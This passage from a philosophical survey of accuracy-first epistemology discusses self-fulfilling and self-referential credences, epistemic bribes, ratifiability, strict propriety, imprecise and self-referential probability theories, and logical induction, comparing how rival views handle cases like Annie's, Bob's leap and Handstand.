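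Carr's methods score opinions that are missing from a credence function, whereas Caie's agent lacks the opinions she needs to calculate an expected score. If we borrowed the idea of neutrality and supposed that rain and dry weather would be equally likely to follow whatever credence she adopted, her best credence in rain would be 0.5 even if she were 0.9 confident of rain. Neutrality about how the weather depends on her credence would therefore make her evidence about the weather irrelevant to which credence is best.

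The two kinds of ignorance also differ in whether experience could remove them. Carr uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and can't conceive what seeing red is like. She could fill this gap by leaving the room. Caie's agent can't fill hers by forming more opinions, because each new opinion also adds to the credence functions she has to assess.

### Coarser options

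The counting argument treats every exact credence function as a separate option, although nobody can choose between credences of 0.7 and 0.7000001. Suppose the agent in Rain could have credences only in steps of 0.1. She would have 121 possible pairs, too few for Caie's triviality result to apply. But 110 of those pairs have unequal credences and so no expected score. The lenient rule permits all 110, as well as the pair 0.5 and 0.5, and forbids only the other ten. Limited precision therefore makes the rule non-trivial but not much more useful.

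Caie considers a different use of coarse options, in which the agent chooses a group of exact credence functions but can't control which member she ends up with. If there are few enough groups, she could in principle have an opinion about how accurate each choice would be. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for four exact options and two dependence hypotheses, where higher numbers are better.

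| Exact option | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 5 | 6 |
| C2 | 3 | 4 |
| C3 | 1 | 2 |
| C4 | 7 | 8 |

C4 is best under both hypotheses. Suppose the agent can choose only between "C1 or C2" and "C3 or C4". The result of each choice depends on which member she would end up with, so the two hypotheses become eight. If she thinks the original hypotheses are equally likely, and that choosing the first group is equally likely to leave her with C1 or C2, that group has an expected value of 4.5. If she is also 90% sure that choosing the second group would leave her with C3, that group has an expected value of only 2.1. She should then choose the first group, even though the best option, C4, is in the second.

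Caie thinks we can't infer anything about a group's members from a verdict about the group. Suppose C3 and C4 are both in the second group. If an agent were sure enough of ending up with C4, that group would have the higher expected value. But if its members were then permissible too, C3 would be permissible partly because she expected not to end up with it. Similarly, when the second group has the lower expected value, it would be wrong to forbid C4 just because she expects to end up with C3. A theory that only assesses groups therefore gives no verdict on particular credences, which Caie regards as a serious problem. He also doubts that there is a good sense in which people control which group their credences belong to without controlling which credences they have.

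This objection is strongest when a group contains very different options, as "C3 or C4" does. If the group is instead all credences in rain between 0.65 and 0.75, and the probability of rain is 0.7 whatever the agent believes, the expected Brier scores for that one credence range only from 0.21 to 0.2125. It then matters little which one she ends up with, so we could reasonably apply the verdict on the group to all its members. But this wouldn't work for Alice and the boss with a threshold, because credences of 0.49 and 0.5 have opposite effects on her promotion.

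### Falling back on the evidence

Caie also describes a view on which an agent should adopt a credence function with the best expected score if she has expected scores for all the credence functions she might adopt. Otherwise, she should have whatever credences her evidence supports. This view distinguishes good credences from bad ones in Rain, because evidence about the weather still counts when expected scores are missing.

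Caie doubts that the view is plausible, and points out that it gives up the ambition of explaining all rational belief by the pursuit of accuracy. If his counting argument works, evidence would explain nearly all rational belief. Accuracy would decide only the remaining cases, such as Annie's, where pursuing it has had some of its strangest consequences.

The switch between the two parts can also seem arbitrary. While Annie has opinions only about (∗) and its negation, the view requires her to have credences of 0.5 and 1. If she then forms an opinion about rain, and isn't certain that her credences don't affect the weather, infinitely many of her options no longer have expected scores. She must follow her evidence about (∗) instead, although rain has nothing to do with whether (∗) is true.

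## Whether the effects of believing should count

When evidence and expected accuracy favour different credences, anyone who explains rational belief by the pursuit of accuracy has to say which to follow. Carr studies this conflict in a case called Handstand. A yoga teacher who is never wrong tells a student that only self-doubt could stop her from doing a handstand. Her chance of succeeding will equal whatever credence she adopts that she will succeed.

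Handstand has the same structure as Bob's leap, but Carr uses it to test conditionalization. Suppose that before the teacher spoke, the student had a credence of 0.5 in success, conditional on her chance equalling her credence. Once she learns that her chance will equal her credence, conditionalization requires her credence in success to be 0.5. As with Bob, the consequentialist rule permits only 0 and 1, so it conflicts with conditionalization. Greaves and Wallace's defence of conditionalization doesn't resolve this conflict, because their expected scores ignore the effects of adopting a credence.

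### Carr's dilemma

Greaves thought intuition favours the extreme credences here, but Carr thinks 0.5 is perfectly reasonable. The student might know from experience that she stays uncertain in such situations, in which case she has no grounds for expecting success or failure. The teacher's information favours neither outcome, and a credence of 0.5 gives them equal probability. Carr also finds it odd that the same evidence could support certainty of success and certainty of failure but no credence in between.

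If we measured a credence's distance from the objective chance instead of from the truth, 0.5 would be permissible, but in Handstand, as in Bob's case, so would every other credence. The new rule would also give strange results in other cases. Suppose the chance of success will differ from the student's credence by 0.5 unless her credence is 0.79, when the chance will also be 0.79. Then 0.79 is the best credence by this measure, though nothing in her evidence supports that number.

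Carr concludes that accuracy-first epistemologists face a dilemma. If they count the effects of adopting a credence, they can still say that rational belief aims at the truth, but they must give up conditionalization in Handstand and coherence in cases like Annie's. If they ignore these effects, they keep both norms but lose their explanation of why anyone should follow those norms. The student can be certain that a credence of 1 would be closer to the truth than 0.5, so she can't defend 0.5 as a way of getting close to the truth.

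The non-consequentialist calculation differs from ordinary expected value. The student knows that a credence of 1 would score 0 if she adopted it. Yet calculated from her present credence of 0.5, its score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for keeping her present credence. If someone knows what a quantity will be, its expected value should be that known amount. Carr therefore denies that the calculation gives the expected inaccuracy of anyone's beliefs. It compares a credence function, considered as a mathematical object, with the truth values at each world, whether or not anyone has those credences there.

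Some effects of belief on truth are a matter of logic. Annie's credence in rain determines which descriptions of that credence are true, yet non-consequentialist dominance allows her to believe a false description of it. We therefore cannot explain why effects should be ignored by saying that the dominance theorem forbids only credences that are worse as a matter of logic, while the link between confidence and handstands is a fact about psychology.

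Carr prefers to ignore the effects of believing, because she thinks beliefs should fit the world rather than change it. But she objects that the usual arguments for non-consequentialist rules appeal to the goal of accuracy, and that goal supports consequentialist rules instead. The rules she prefers seem to agree with the norm of following the evidence, but she says nobody has yet explained why they agree.

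### States of belief and acts of believing

Konek and Levinstein think they can ignore the effects of believing and still treat accuracy as the source of epistemic value, because they separate a state of belief from the act of entering it. Joyce had drawn a similar distinction to deal with Annie's incoherent credences, and Carr replied that it doesn't help with Handstand. A credence of 1 in the handstand is coherent. The only thing wrong with it is that the student reached it by violating conditionalization, and we can't both recommend and condemn that change of credence.

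Konek and Levinstein avoid this problem by judging only the belief state. They start from an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because we try to make the world fit our desires and our beliefs fit the world.

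On their view, an action is good to the extent that it makes the world the way the agent wants it to be, and a belief state is good to the extent that it is accurate. If God believes there is light when there is none, the belief has no epistemic value yet, even if it is about to cause light. It gains value once there is light, but only because it is then true.

They turn this into the single rule that an agent should prefer whatever she estimates to be most valuable, with value measured differently for acts and states. Let P(w) be her credence in world w, u(w) how much she wants w to be actual, and I(q, w) the inaccuracy of credence function q in w.

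Value of act A in w: [P(w would be actual if she did A) / P(w)] × u(w)

Value of state q in w: −I(q, w)

An agent estimates the value of an act by multiplying its value in each world w by P(w) and adding the results. The two occurrences of P(w) cancel, which leaves the usual formula of causal decision theory. If she wants only accuracy, this formula is the causal consequentialist rule. The same procedure applied to a state gives the non-consequentialist expected score. Both calculations are therefore legitimate, one for assessing acts and the other for assessing states.

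Konek and Levinstein argue that only the assessment of states concerns epistemic rationality. On their view, assessing an act by its results is a practical matter, even if the agent cares only about accuracy. We could also assess building the Large Hadron Collider by how much accuracy would result, but nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to build one. Greaves's opponents had raised this kind of worry before. One possible reply is that epistemic norms by definition apply only to beliefs, which would explain why they don't cover building colliders but not why they should ignore the effects of beliefs.

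They answer Carr's objection that their rule is no longer a means to accuracy by comparing two ways of choosing a birthday present for one's partner. One is to buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The other is to find out what she wants and buy that. The pill may produce a better match between gift and desire, but only the second strategy produces the match in the right way. In the same way, they think, rational credences are a good means to the kind of accuracy that comes from fitting beliefs to the world.

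In Marxen's competing example, a car trader chooses between a new car and a used one with the same market value, but the new car will lose value as soon as the trader buys it. The car's value doesn't consist in how it came to have that value, but a trader who wants a valuable car should obviously take the loss into account. In the same way, the fact that accuracy alone makes a belief valuable doesn't show that someone pursuing accuracy may ignore the effects of believing.

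Marxen's example seems closer to accuracy-first epistemology. We object to the socks because we care about respecting the partner's wishes as well as satisfying them. If we likewise care how beliefs come to match the world, accuracy is not the only thing that matters. Konek and Levinstein can say that this is what it means to value beliefs as representations, but then direction of fit explains more of their theory than accuracy does.

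### What the ranking of states permits

Direction of fit isn't enough to rule out epistemic bribes. Suppose Emily has already taken the bribe, so she has credence 0 that the child she can see is there and credence 1 that each of the ten others will come out. These credences are coherent, so by strict propriety she expects her own state to be the most accurate. A rule that only required her to have the state she ranks highest would therefore permit any coherent credences.

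Konek and Levinstein prevent this with a principle they call Deference to Chance. When an agent is certain that a state's expected score under the objective chances differs from the one she calculates, she should use the chances to estimate its inaccuracy. Emily knows there is a child in front of her, so the chance of that is 1. She should estimate a score of 1 for her own state and a score of 0 for credence 1 in all eleven propositions. She is irrational because she ought to prefer the second state to her own, even though its expected score would be 5 if she adopted it. If she instead believes what she sees and has credence 0.5 that each of the other children will come out, she has no such reason to prefer another state.

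So the principle about chance is a large part of what excludes the bribe. Konek and Levinstein defend it on grounds of accuracy, since the corrected estimates are expected to be closer to the truth on every chance function compatible with Emily's evidence. But they accept that it isn't fully general. If the children rewarded her for having a false belief about the chances, deferring to the chances she believed in would give the wrong result.

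Their account treats a person as irrational if she prefers, or given her evidence ought to prefer, some state other than her own. They assume she knows her own credences. Bob then passes this test with any credence, because each one matches the chance it produces. The student in Handstand may keep her credence of 0.5, as Carr wanted, but she would also pass with 0.2 or 0.9, so the account doesn't explain why she should conditionalize. Friedrich passes if his credence that the day will be terrible is 0.4, but also if he is certain that it will be, since his certainty makes it terrible. This improves on requiring him to be certain, but it still permits the belief that seemed irrational.

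With the gradual boss, Alice is rational only if her credence is 0.5. If her boss has a threshold, no credence is permitted, because whatever credence she has, she ought to prefer a different one. Annie is in the same position with (∗). The state-based account therefore changes where the triviality arises but does not remove it. Bob's case goes from a tie between two credences to permission for all of them, and Alice's goes from a definite recommendation to permission for none.

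Konek and Levinstein accept that some situations make rationality impossible, and say that the fault lies with the world. In their example, Betsy has two buttons that pay money into her account. Sensors detect which button she prefers, and that button pays $50 while the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one button pays $10 and the other pays nothing. Whatever her preferences, she can see that she ought to have different ones.

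In *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2018) denies that there are any such dilemmas. For him, being rational means doing as well as one can in one's situation. On this view, it is natural to choose credences by what would happen if one adopted them, since Alice can then do her best with a credence of 0.5.

### Credences that still look best once adopted

In *Accuracy, Ratification, and the Scope of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2018), Joyce tries to count the effects of believing without accepting Emily's bribe. As Marxen presents the view, we choose credences partly to use them, for instance to price bets or estimate other quantities. Credences we would want to replace as soon as we had them are useless for this. Joyce therefore gives special status to ratifiable credences. A credence function is ratifiable if, on the supposition that the agent has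 adopted it, no other has a better expected score.

Emily's denial has a better expected score than honesty, but it isn't ratifiable. If she denies what she sees, all ten hidden children will come out, so credence 1 in all eleven propositions would get a perfect score of 0. Marxen adds that Emily couldn't rely on her denial to decide whether to kick a ball hard without looking. Honesty is ratifiable, because once she believes the visible child is there, 0.5 is the best credence in each of the other propositions.

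On Marxen's statement of Joyce's rule, a credence function is irrational only if some ratifiable alternative has a better expected score. Denial isn't ratifiable, so it can't make honesty irrational. But the rule also permits denial, because no alternative has a better expected score. We could forbid denial by also requiring permitted credences to be ratifiable. With a threshold boss, however, none of Alice's credences is ratifiable, so the original rule permits all of them and the stronger rule permits none.

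The table uses the weaker rule. It gives the credences each theory permits, counting only Alice's credence in the promotion itself.

| Rule | Bob, or the student in Handstand | Emily | Friedrich | Alice, boss with a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count all effects | 0 or 1 | denial | certainty | 0.5 |
| Count effects, but only ratifiable rivals can disqualify | 0 or 1 | honesty, denial or partial denial | certainty | any |
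| Rank states, with Deference to Chance | any | honesty | 0.4 or certainty | none |

Ratifiability doesn't break Bob's tie, because certainty of success and certainty of failure are both ratifiable. It doesn't help Friedrich either. If he becomes certain that the day will be terrible, it will be, so certainty still looks best and rules out his credence of 0.4. Joyce accepts that self-fulfilling credences are rational in a case like Bob's. Marxen replies that this is much less plausible for Friedrich, because his evidence supports a different credence.

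Marxen also questions the appeal to usefulness. In one of his examples, a physicist named Tamara has strong evidence that her son committed a terrible crime. If she believes it, she will fall into despair and miss the deadline for a grant that would let her answer many of her research questions. Even if we count the accuracy of her later credences, ratifiability seems to protect her belief in her son's guilt, because if she doubted it, a higher credence would still look more accurate. But if credences matter because we use them, Marxen sees no reason to consider only whether she can use them when she first adopts them. The answers she would get with the grant would be useful for years.

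One could reply that Tamara has to reason with her present credences before she can have later ones. That gives present credences some priority, but it doesn't show that a theory should ignore the later ones. Usefulness therefore seems to support ratifiability only if we add a reason for caring more about the present.

### Accepting the consequentialist verdicts

Pettigrew and Joyce also disagree about what an accuracy argument is. Pettigrew treats credences as options and applies a principle of decision theory to them. Joyce now prefers the principle that if one credence function dominates another, every consistent body of evidence supports the first one better. This is the kind of link between accuracy and evidence that Carr asks for, but we can still ask why accuracy at a world where Annie couldn't have the credences should affect how well her evidence supports them. Pettigrew doesn't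 need to answer that question, but his approach makes it harder to explain why the effects of choosing a credence shouldn't count when the effects of other choices do.

In *Making Things Right* (2018), Pettigrew accepts that the effects of believing count. According to Marxen, he holds that Emily should deny what she sees, and he tries to explain why this seems wrong. On this account, we judge beliefs by whether they fit the evidence because this is much easier than calculating expected accuracy. The shortcut nearly always gives the right answer, so we trust it even in the bizarre cases where it fails.

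Marxen replies that a shortcut is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the mistakes it causes, and that this one would cause many if Pettigrew were right. He describes a man who doubts that he and his partner will eat at a burger restaurant tonight. The wait there is long, so if he were certain they would go, he would order at once, and then they would go. The consequentialist rule therefore requires him to be certain.

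The errors also extend to related beliefs. If Sony should be certain of doing badly in mathematics, he should also be certain or nearly certain that his average will fall and his parents will be frustrated. Another example is meant to show that our objection to such beliefs isn't just practical. Someone who was certain of an imminent loud noise would probably shout a warning across the room, and the shout would itself be a loud noise. The certainty would do no harm, but it still seems irrational.

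These cases make it hard to dismiss the intuition as a reaction to magical children. However, Marxen's way of counting mistakes may overstate how much accuracy people lose by using the shortcut, since they rarely become certain in these situations. If they couldn't become certain by trying, they lose little accuracy that they could have had. That would help explain why people rely on evidence, but not why Friedrich's certainty would still seem irrational if he achieved it.

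Pettigrew's explanation is also aimed at verdicts that seem wrong, and doesn't address cases where the verdict is tied or missing. Bob still has two opposite credences that are equally good. And if Caie's counting argument succeeds, most of an ordinary person's possible credences have no expected score to compare.

### Doubts about strict propriety

The non-consequentialist ranking depends on strict propriety, which ensures that coherent agents approve of their own credences. Carr points out that this property can become trivial if we count the effects of believing evidentially, by conditioning on which credences the agent has. To have the best expected score, an agent must be transparent, so she gives credence 0 to having any credences except her own. She then can't condition on having other credences, because that would mean dividing by 0. Rival credences therefore have no defined expected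 score, so none can have a better score than hers.

Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, object to propriety even when beliefs have no effects. They accept that people shouldn't have credences that make some other credences look more accurate by their own standards. As David Lewis argued, someone who really trusted a method of forming beliefs would switch to a competitor if the method rated it higher. But this constrains the combination of a person's credences and her way of valuing accuracy. It doesn't follow that every coherent person must approve of her own credences under every acceptable measure of accuracy.

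Joyce had argued for the stronger claim on the grounds that any coherent credences could be the rational ones for somebody. That person might learn that the credences match the objective chances, and an accuracy measure should not then count against them. Blackwell and Drucker reply that some coherent credences could never be rational in this way. For example, a coherent person could be certain that p has a chance of 1 while having credence 0 in p. Beliefs about beliefs provide other examples, since nobody could rationally be certain that there are no beliefs at this moment.

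Their positive argument concerns people who notice a mistake. Suppose a woman learns that a die landed even. She means to conditionalize, which would give her a credence of 1/3 that it landed six, but she mistakenly ends up with 1/2. When she notices, it seems rational to change to 1/3. But if she uses her current credence to calculate expected Brier scores, 1/2 gets 0.25 and 1/3 gets 0.278, so correcting the mistake looks like a loss of accuracy.

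One reply is that she can conditionalize on her discovery of the slip, since it is new evidence. This works only if she already has a credence of 1/3 in six, conditional on 1/3 being the credence she would have had without the slip. Blackwell and Drucker say that she may never have considered what to think if she failed to conditionalize, and that rationality doesn't require her to have considered it. They accept that ideal agents might never make such mistakes, but say that restricting propriety to ideal agents would make it less relevant to everyone else.

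They also compare propriety with a similar requirement on practical desires. It would be absurd to accept only those desires that make every possible intention the best one to have, because we want to be able to criticise people who are too lazy or weak-willed to do what would best satisfy their desires. The comparison isn't exact, because a person's intentions don't usually supply the probabilities by which we judge them, whereas her credences are both what she is judging and the probabilities she uses. The die example seems more damaging because it doesn't depend on the analogy.

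Blackwell and Drucker would keep epistemic decision theory as a theory of how people can get more of what they value epistemically, but they no longer expect it to determine what people ought to believe. Practical decision theory can likewise recommend killing to a murderer with certain desires, and this is no objection to it because condemning murder belongs to ethics. Decision theory might therefore imply that the scientist who needs a religious grant would get more accurate beliefs by believing in God, while epistemology implies that he shouldn't believe in God.

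This answers the objection from bribes by greatly reducing the role of decision theory. If someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain only wants to minimise the expected gap between credence and truth, certainty of rain is better than her current credence, with an expected gap of 0.3 rather than 0.42. Decision theory may have to recommend certainty, and another theory must explain why certainty is wrong. Decision theory also can't rule out a coherent person who has a credence of 0.99 in some contingent claim whatever else she supposes. Epistemology must now separate good beliefs from bad ones, and accuracy no longer explains how it does so.

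### Counting only a belief's effects on itself

A more recent proposal is to count only some effects. Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, defends Counterfactualism, the view that people should believe what it would be best for them to believe. He combines it with a principle called Local Value, on which a belief doesn't become better by causing other good beliefs. Emily's denial would be false, and under Local Value the ten true beliefs it makes possible don't count in its favour.

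Roth argues for Counterfactualism using self-undermining beliefs. Suppose all the evidence in a murder case points to your friend Artie, who is guilty, but you can't bring yourself to believe it. The sentence "Artie is the murderer, and I don't believe it" is then true, and you have excellent evidence for it. Yet you clearly shouldn't believe it, because it would be false if you did. A norm of believing whatever is true, or whatever the evidence supports, seems to require you to believe it.

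Roth thinks the underlying problem is that what you should believe can't depend on whether you believe it. If you may believe something, believing it shouldn't remove the permission. He calls this principle Normative Invariance and argues that Counterfactualism guarantees it. Some philosophers deny that consequentialism about actions satisfies this principle. Suppose a man bets on a coin that will be tossed only if he bets, and he loses. In hindsight he should have refused. But if he had refused, the coin would not have been tossed, and it seems that betting would then have had only an even chance of losing.

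Roth replies with a version in which a friend could have vetoed the bet. We readily say that the friend could have prevented the loss, which suggests that if the friend had vetoed the bet, it would still have been true that the bet would have lost. His defence of Normative Invariance therefore depends on a disputed view about conditionals, and he notes that existing theories don't predict it.

He also uses the Artie example against Pettigrew. If we judged beliefs only by whether they fit the evidence, believing the sentence about Artie should seem fine. Pettigrew could answer that we check the evidence a person would have after forming the belief, when introspection would show that she believes Artie is guilty. The shortcut would then give the right verdict about Artie, but it would no longer count against Friedrich's certainty, which would also fit his evidence once he was certain.

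Roth thinks Konek and Levinstein must also tell you to believe the sentence. That doesn't seem to follow, because they judge each state by what a person in that state ought to prefer. If you believed the sentence and knew that you did, you would know it was false and would prefer a different state. Roth's objection about desires is harder for them to answer. Suppose you will get many good desires if you first want a parcel that plainly contains mud. Wanting the mud seems as misguided as accepting Emily's bribe, but desires have the opposite direction of fit from beliefs, so Konek and Levinstein can't reject this bribe for the reason they reject Emily's.

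Counterfactualism doesn't settle whether someone in Bob's position should believe he will succeed or fail. In William James's original version of the leap, a climber will succeed if he believes he can make the jump and fail if he believes he can't. Roth accepts this tie, concluding that the climber may believe either and that rationality can therefore permit opposite beliefs on the same evidence. Local Value doesn't help with Friedrich, whose certainty would make itself true without affecting any other belief.

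Roth's two principles are about beliefs, but we can apply them to Annie's credences by judging each one separately. The best credences are still 0.5 in (∗) and 1 in its negation, even though neither is credited for making the other more accurate. This is the same incoherent pair that Caie's criterion required.

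## Theories of probability that can refer to themselves

All the rules compared so far treat Annie's credence in (∗) as a single number, which is either below 0.5 or not. Some logicians instead represent credences differently, so that people can have opinions about their own credences without contradiction.

### Why Annie can't meet all three requirements

Ideally, Annie would be coherent and transparent, and her credence in (∗) would be precise, meaning a single number. Caie's argument from introspection rules out this combination, because her credence would have to be 1 if it were below 0.5 and 0 if it weren't.

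Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that a rational person never learns that her own opinions run against the truth in this way, so Alice shouldn't believe what she hears about her boss. Campbell-Moore replies that Annie can't avoid the problem like this, because once we code sentences as numbers, arithmetic is enough to prove that (∗) is equivalent to the claim about her credence.

We could also ban such sentences, for example by using a separate notion of credence for each level of language. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues that this would rule out too much. "Annie is certain that Bob has some credence strictly between 0 and 1" generalises over everything Bob might have an opinion about. A language that can express such generalisations and ordinary arithmetic already contains sentences like (∗). People can also produce such sentences by accident.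 Suppose Smith, a candidate, says he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark was partly about itself.

### Indeterminate credence

In 2012, Caie proposed giving up the assumption that a person must either have a belief or lack it. He was considering full belief in sentences like "I do not believe that this sentence is true". On his proposal, someone can have an indeterminate belief, neither believing the sentence nor failing to believe it. This means giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a claim or its negation holds. If we apply this to Annie, it is indeterminate whether her credence in (∗) is below 0.5, so we can't derive a contradiction by considering the two cases separately.

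*Belief and rational indeterminacy* (2021) defends a different view, on which it can be indeterminate what rationality itself permits or requires.

Indeterminate credences are hard to score. The Brier score is calculated from a numerical credence and a truth value, but Annie has no determinate credence in (∗), and (∗) has no determinate truth value. We could instead list the scores she would get on (∗) with each precise credence. These range from 0.25 to 1, and a determinate credence of 0.5 scores 0.25, the best in that range. Accuracy therefore gives her no reason to prefer indeterminacy, and the case for it has to rest on coherence and introspection.

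### Ranges of credence

Campbell-Moore adapts a theory of truth that Saul Kripke developed for the liar sentence. Kripke evaluated sentences in stages, starting with those that don't mention truth. For example, "0 = 0" is true at the first stage, so the sentence "'0 = 0' is true" is true at the next. The liar sentence never gets a truth value, because we would already need its truth value to evaluate it.

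Campbell-Moore's version also covers sentences about credence. To evaluate a claim about Annie's credence in A, we first evaluate A in every world she thinks possible. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and A is true in one, false in another and has no value yet in the third. Her credence in A must end up between 1/3 and 2/3. So "Annie's credence in A is at least 0.3" is already true and "at least 0.7" is already false, but "at least 0.5" has no value yet. If we keep evaluating, we reach a stage where another round changes nothing.

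If Annie is certain about everything else, (∗) still has no value at this final stage, and her credence in it is the whole range from 0 to 1. "(∗) or not-(∗)" has no value either, so she is not certain of it, although ordinary coherence requires her to be. Introspection must also be reworded so that if it is true that Annie's credence in A is at least r, then she is certain that it is. Introspection then no longer leads to a contradiction, because neither "Annie's credence in (∗) is at least 0.5" nor its negation counts as true.

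In her thesis, Campbell-Moore shows how to score these ranges. A sentence without a truth value counts as 0 when we score the lower end of the range and as 1 when we score the upper end. In the three-world example, the truth values are 1, 0 and 0 for the lower end, and 1, 0 and 1 for the upper end. The credences with the best expected Brier scores are 1/3 and 2/3, which are the ends of the range that the evaluation produced.

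This method gives Annie's range for (∗) a perfect score at both ends. But it would give the range from 0 to 1 a perfect score for any sentence without a truth value, and that range gives her no idea what to expect.

### Sets of credences

Campbell-Moore's thesis also develops a theory that represents a person's opinions by a set of precise, coherent credence functions. To test a set, we take each member in turn, suppose that it gives Annie's credences, and work out which credences would then be most accurate. The set is stable if the resulting credences make up the same set. For (∗), the set {0, 1} is stable, because if Annie had either credence, the other would be most accurate. Annie therefore has both credences at once instead of switching between them as before.

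The stable set can depend on evidence. Suppose a basketball player is 0.9 confident that she will make a free throw if and only if her credence that she will make it is below 0.5, and 0.1 confident that she will make it whatever her credence. If her credence is below 0.5, she should be certain that she will make the shot. Otherwise she should give it a 10% chance, so her stable set is {0.1, 1}.

Some philosophers think sets of credences should have no gaps, so a set containing 0 and 1 must also contain everything in between. Campbell-Moore rejects this for (∗), because neither 0 nor 1 ever makes 0.5 look best.

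Imprecision can also spread from one person to another. Suppose Bob knows that his friend's credence in heads is the set {0.1, 0.9}. Bob then has credence {0, 1} that his friend's credence is below 0.5, even though he knows exactly what his friend thinks.

Jack Spencer raised an objection, which Campbell-Moore leaves open, that the original problem returns if Annie's set of credences is fully transparent to her. If her state of mind is the whole set {0, 1}, she should know this by introspection. Consider the sentence "Not all of Annie's credences in this sentence are at least 0.5". If she knows that her set contains 0, she can infer that the sentence is true, so her only credence in it should be 1. But then the sentence is false, and her only credence should be 0.

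Scoring is also harder for sets than for ranges. Campbell-Moore cites results showing that no strictly proper measure scores each set of credences with a single number. She suggests using a set of scores instead, one for each member. Whether (∗) is true or false, {0, 1} then has scores of 0 and 1, while a precise credence of 0.5 has a score of 0.25. The set does better if we compare best scores and worse if we compare averages or worst scores. She says the details of minimising a set of scores still need working out. In a later talk, *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios* (2018), she still recommends imprecise probabilities when every opinion a person could adopt would make them want to change their mind.

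### Precise credences with less self-knowledge

We can keep both precision and coherence if we give up some transparency. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2022) does this with axioms for a single notion of probability that applies to every sentence, including sentences about probability. It keeps classical logic and most of the usual probability axioms, and adds the rule that anything provable in the system has probability 1.

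Their system can't include the principle that whoever is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it. To see why, suppose Annie is certain of the sentence "Annie is not certain of this sentence". By the principle, she is certain that she is certain of it, so she is also certain that the sentence is false. But she can't coherently be certain of both a sentence and its negation, so she is not certain of it. This proves the sentence, so by the added rule she must be certain of it, which is a contradiction.

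The proof applies the added rule to a statement derived from introspection, so it only shows that introspection can't be an axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that introspection might still hold in particular models of the system. They also show that the converse principle, that anyone who is certain that she is certain of something is certain of it, can be an axiom without contradiction.

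The Brier score works normally here, because credences are precise and sentences are true or false. But the axioms only require coherence and don't determine which coherent credences Annie should have. If she has a credence of 0.3 in (∗), for example, she must be 0.7 confident that her credence is at least 0.5, which is false. Her credences in (∗) and its negation then have a total score of 0.98, compared with 0.50 for the best coherent pair.

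Paul Christiano and his co-authors keep much more transparency. As Campbell-Moore explains, they showed that coherence is consistent with an approximate form of introspection, which applies only to open intervals. Where P(A) is Annie's credence in A:

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

Annie can then know her credence to within any margin of error, however small, but she may not know its exact value. Under this principle, her credence in (∗) must be exactly 0.5, because Caie's argument still rules out every other value. She is then certain that her credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 0.5 confident that it is below 0.5. A credence of 0.5 also gives her the best score a coherent person can get, so in this case approximate introspection and accuracy lead to the same credence.

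The drawback is a strange attitude to infinity. If Annie's credence is below 0.5, it must be below it by at least 1/n for some whole number n. She is 0.5 confident that there is such a number, but for each n she is certain that her credence isn't 1/n or more below 0.5. Campbell-Moore notes a more extreme failure of the same kind in Christiano's construction, which makes someone certain that some number has a property and also certain, for every n, that no number up to n has it. Her own theory of ranges can avoid this.

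These theories are less decisive about self-fulfilling sentences. In Campbell-Moore's version of Handstand, the student will succeed if and only if her credence that she will succeed is at least 0.5.

| Representation | Credence in (∗) | Credence in the handstand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges | from 0 to 1 | 0, 1 or the range from 0 to 1 |
| Sets | {0, 1} | 0, 1 or {0, 1} |
| Precise, with approximate introspection | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

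Accuracy can rule out 0.5 in the last row, but certainty of success and certainty of failure are both perfectly accurate. So changing the representation doesn't break the tie that Greaves found in Bob's case.

### Logical induction

The theories above describe someone who has already worked out all the logical consequences of her beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that is still working them out. Each day the reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

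Traders can buy or sell shares in a sentence at a price equal to the reasoner's probability for it. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor. Its probabilities may be incoherent on any given day, but the probability of each sentence converges over time, and the limiting probabilities are coherent.

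The self-knowledge theorem is about the reasoner's beliefs on day n about its own probabilities on day n. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be sentences that a program can list efficiently, and let a and b be two probabilities, with a below b. For any efficiently computable margins dₙ that shrink towards 0, there are errors eₙ that also shrink towards 0, such that:

- If Pₙ(Aₙ) is between a + dₙ and b − dₙ, then Pₙ("Pₙ(Aₙ) is between a and b") is above 1 − eₙ.
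- If Pₙ(Aₙ) is below a − dₙ or above b + dₙ, then Pₙ("Pₙ(Aₙ) is between a and b") is below eₙ.

The reasoner's self-knowledge becomes nearly perfect except when its probability is very close to a or b, and that exception prevents the contradiction. Let Sₙ be the sentence "the probability of Sₙ on day n is below 0.8". If its price is 0.7, Sₙ is true, and a trader who buys a share makes $0.30. If its price is 0.9, Sₙ is false, and a trader who sells a share makes $0.90. If the price were noticeably above or below 0.8 on infinitely many days, a trader could repeat these trades forever. The price must therefore approach 0.8, and the same argument works for any threshold p between 0 and 1.

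Traders can't exploit the remaining tiny differences by buying just below 0.8 and selling at 0.8, because the definition requires their trades to vary continuously with the price. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full version of the work, illustrates this with a friend who will scan your brain at 10am tomorrow. You have to give a probability to the claim "At 10am tomorrow, I will give this claim a probability below 80%." A logical inductor's answer ends up so close to 80% that it can't predict which side of 80% the scan will show.

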